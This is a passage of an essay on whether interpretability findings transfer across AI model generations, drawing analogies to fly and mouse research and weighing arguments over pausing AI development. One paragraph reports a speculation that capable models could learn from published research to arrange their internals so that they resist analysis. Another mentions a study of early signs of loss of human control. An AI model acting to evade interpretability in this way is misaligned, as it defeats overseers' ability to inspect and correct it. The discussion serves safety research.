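The conflict with Tigges and colleagues may be smaller than it seems. Disabling Pythia's name movers alone slightly improved its accuracy, but disabling them together with the S-inhibition heads cut it to 38% and made the model prefer the wrong name. So these heads mattered even though disabling the name movers alone didn't show it, much as backup heads hid the importance of name movers in GPT-2 small. The same kinds of head may occur in many models but vary in relative importance. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name only 57%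 of the time, against 99.3% in Wang and colleagues' test. A gap that large suggests that Xu posed the task differently, so Xu's other figures should be treated with some caution.

A finding also has to be general within its own network before it can carry over to another, and the circuits that Rai and colleagues tested often were not.

### Measures of similarity that disagree

Researchers can also compare networks by their internal activity, without looking for circuits. *Beyond Language* and *Convergence Without Understanding*, both from 2026, did this and reached different conclusions. *Beyond Language* compares how models represent 18 concepts, using two measures on which 1 is a perfect match. GPT-2 and Llama, a later model from another company, scored above 0.77, and two models from the same family scored above 0.90.

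*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights were alike mainly in how they first processed a text, and diverged in the later steps that produce an answer. As a control, the paper also compared untrained networks with random weights, which scored higher for similarity (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). A high score can therefore come from a shared architecture, and is hard to interpret unless researchers have also tested untrained networks.

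How similar two models appear depends heavily on the measure used, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes evidence that models agree only weakly overall but agree about which items are close neighbours. For instance, two models might both place "cat" near "dog" but arrange less closely related words differently.

Experiments that disable heads seem to be better evidence than any of these scores, because they show which parts a network uses. They suggest that some algorithms carry over between models in the same family, but that the details carry over much less.

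### Behaviours that only stronger models have

A model that lacks a behaviour can't yield findings about it that carry over to newer models. GPT-2 small, for example, cannot plan and carry out a cyberattack, so researchers cannot find the mechanism for one inside it. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tests the hypothesis that early signs of a loss of human control appear mainly in models capable of complex plans. Its 13 models include one older and smaller model for comparison. One such model is too little evidence to locate the level of ability at which these signs appear, since it could differ from the others for reasons besides its ability.

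Mouse research has the same limit, since it cannot reveal a side effect caused by a virus that mice do not carry. But studying an organism can still reveal some of what underlies a trait it lacks. Hox genes in flies, which have no spine, led biologists to the genes that help lay out ours. Similarly, a stronger model's ability to plan might depend on components that weaker models also have, such as attention heads that copy earlier text.

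Barez and colleagues raise the possibility that capable models could learn from published research methods to arrange their internal workings in ways that resist analysis. This is speculative and has no parallel in fly genetics, but it would mean that a tool could work on a frozen model and fail on its successor partly because researchers had published the tool's method.

### An illustration of how findings might be lost

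Nobody seems to have measured what share of interpretability findings still hold in the next generation of models. If 80% did each time, an invented figure, about a third of the original findings (0.8⁵) would still hold after five generations.

The average can mislead if some findings are more durable than others. Suppose half of them hold for every model, and each of the rest has a 60% chance of surviving each change of model. The first change again preserves 80% of the findings, but after five changes 54% still hold. Checking old results on one new model would therefore not show how many hold in the long run.

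Now suppose researchers make 100 findings a year and a new generation of models arrives every year. The number of findings that apply to the current models will settle at 500, because at that point 100 findings stop applying with each new generation, as many as researchers add. If developers stop building new models for five years, all the findings continue to apply and the number rises to 1,000. When developers start again, it falls back toward 500.

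| Years after building resumes | Findings that apply to current models | Without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 1 | 900 | 500 |
| 2 | 820 | 500 |
| 5 | 664 | 500 |
| 10 | 554 | 500 |

A pause stops findings from going out of date only for existing models, but researchers would know the most just as building resumed, when developers could use that knowledge to design the next model. A permanent slowdown would have a more lasting effect. With a new generation every five years, the number of findings that still apply would settle at 2,500 just before each change. Both calculations assume that researchers can keep making 100 findings a year about the same models, which is in doubt.

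### Advantages and limits of studying a network

Even the best maps of the fly's brain don't show how strong each synapse is. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose (2023) emphasises that researchers can read and change everything inside an artificial network at almost no cost. They can also repeat an experiment exactly, which avoids problems like the one with ALS mice that had lost copies of the mutant gene. But they can still choose poor test sentences, and seeing a weight doesn't tell them what it is for.

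Staying with one problem also gives researchers time to correct their mistakes. Barez and colleagues describe work on small networks that learned a kind of abstract algebra. In 2023, one team explained the networks' method. In 2024, another argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025, a third showed that both explanations were incomplete and gave a broader account that covered them. If everyone had moved on to new networks in 2023, the first explanation might still be accepted.

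However, a frozen network gives researchers less to study than an organism does. Biologists understood retrons only after they exposed bacteria to phages, and they learned about CRISPR from wild microbes. A frozen network has no comparable ecology, and its only development was its training. Researchers can vary its inputs almost endlessly, connect it to software tools or let it interact with other models, but they can study how it formed only if the developer kept a record. Pythia's saved versions are such a record, but most models have no public equivalent.

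AI systems can also do much of the research. If they let a field do twenty years of work in two, it will also use up each tool's easy findings ten times as fast. The field would make more discoveries per year, but not necessarily more for the same amount of work. It could then stall if people or AI systems didn't develop the next tool quickly enough.

If software could quickly find the circuits in any new model, researchers might have little need to carry findings over from old ones. Trott considers this objection and replies that they would still need a theory of which models are alike to make sense of the results. That is a good reply for science, but for safety, a quick and reliable analysis of the model a company is about to release might be enough. A frozen model would then be valuable mainly for developing the method. The amount of computation required is still an obstacle. According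 to Barez and colleagues, one method of tracing a network's computations can take thousands of hours of processor time for a model with 9 billion weights, and the largest models are far bigger.

Hardware would probably keep improving during a pause. Belrose expected the computing power a dollar buys to double every 2.5 years, which would make it 16 times greater after ten years. Experiments on a frozen model would become much cheaper. But the system people use would also become more capable, even with frozen weights, because users could afford to let the model try more ideas and check its own work.

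### The argument over a pause

In a 2020 passage that Trott quotes, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that if networks had little in common, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". A pause would stop those changes for a while.

*Pause For Thought* (2023) describes a debate about pausing AI development among people who thought AI was dangerous. They disagreed about what a pause should involve and whether it would help. Most versions of a pause would ban training models above some level and leave existing ones available for research.

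Belrose opposed a pause partly because researchers need something realistic to test their ideas on. Before GPT-3 in 2020, people working on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend) had no capable general model to experiment with. Belrose thinks most of their theories failed and some misled the field. Others in the debate defended parts of that early work.

Research on the fly's clock supports the premise that theory goes wrong without experiments. Biologists' first two explanations of *period* were wrong, but better experiments on the same species led them to the right one. Alignment researchers had no suitable model before 2020, but during a pause they would have the best ones built so far, so their earlier record is weak evidence about how a pause would go. Belrose's argument is stronger for dangers that only more capable models have, since more work on existing models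 cannot reveal those.

Some supporters of a pause argue that researchers can still learn a great deal from existing models. The history of biology supports this view, because researchers kept making major discoveries in flies, yeast and *E. coli* after experts had expected the discoveries to run out. It gives less reason to think that discoveries about existing models would make later ones safe, as leptin's disappointing results as a treatment suggest.

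Critics of a very long pause accept that extra time would help safety research, but expect the benefits to diminish and the drawbacks to grow as the pause goes on. The history of biology supports their argument for any single tool, since the Heidelberg screen found nearly every gene it could detect. It supports the argument less well for research as a whole, because new tools and questions repeatedly revived work on the same species. Biologists also took decades to explain the CRISPR repeats and the scurfy mouse, so a pause of six months or two years would produce comparable discoveries only if research on neural networks moves much faster.

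*Pause For Thought* also describes a "surgical" pause, which would start just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the most advanced models to study. It would last only as long as the leading developers could stop without losing their lead. The late start fits the evidence that some behaviours appear only in stronger models, but nobody knows how to recognise the right moment to pause.

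Other people would rather slow development than stop it, for example by making a year's progress take five or ten years. Nobody would then have to decide when to stop or when to start again. Defenders of a pause answer that governments could enforce it more easily than a slowdown, and could lift it if safety research got stuck without stronger models.

The history of research on flies and mice has no bearing on whether rival countries would respect either policy. It also cannot settle whether AI would advance dangerously fast once a pause ended, as Belrose worries, or whether a temporary pause might become permanent, a worry of Matthew Barnett's that *Pause For Thought* summarises.

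It is more relevant to a proposal to halt development until scientists understand the current models, allow one step forward, and then halt again. Somebody would have to judge when scientists understood a model well enough. Biologists repeatedly thought they had solved DNA replication, so the judgement should probably rest on something other than the researchers' confidence, such as whether they can predict a model's behaviour in tests they have not seen.
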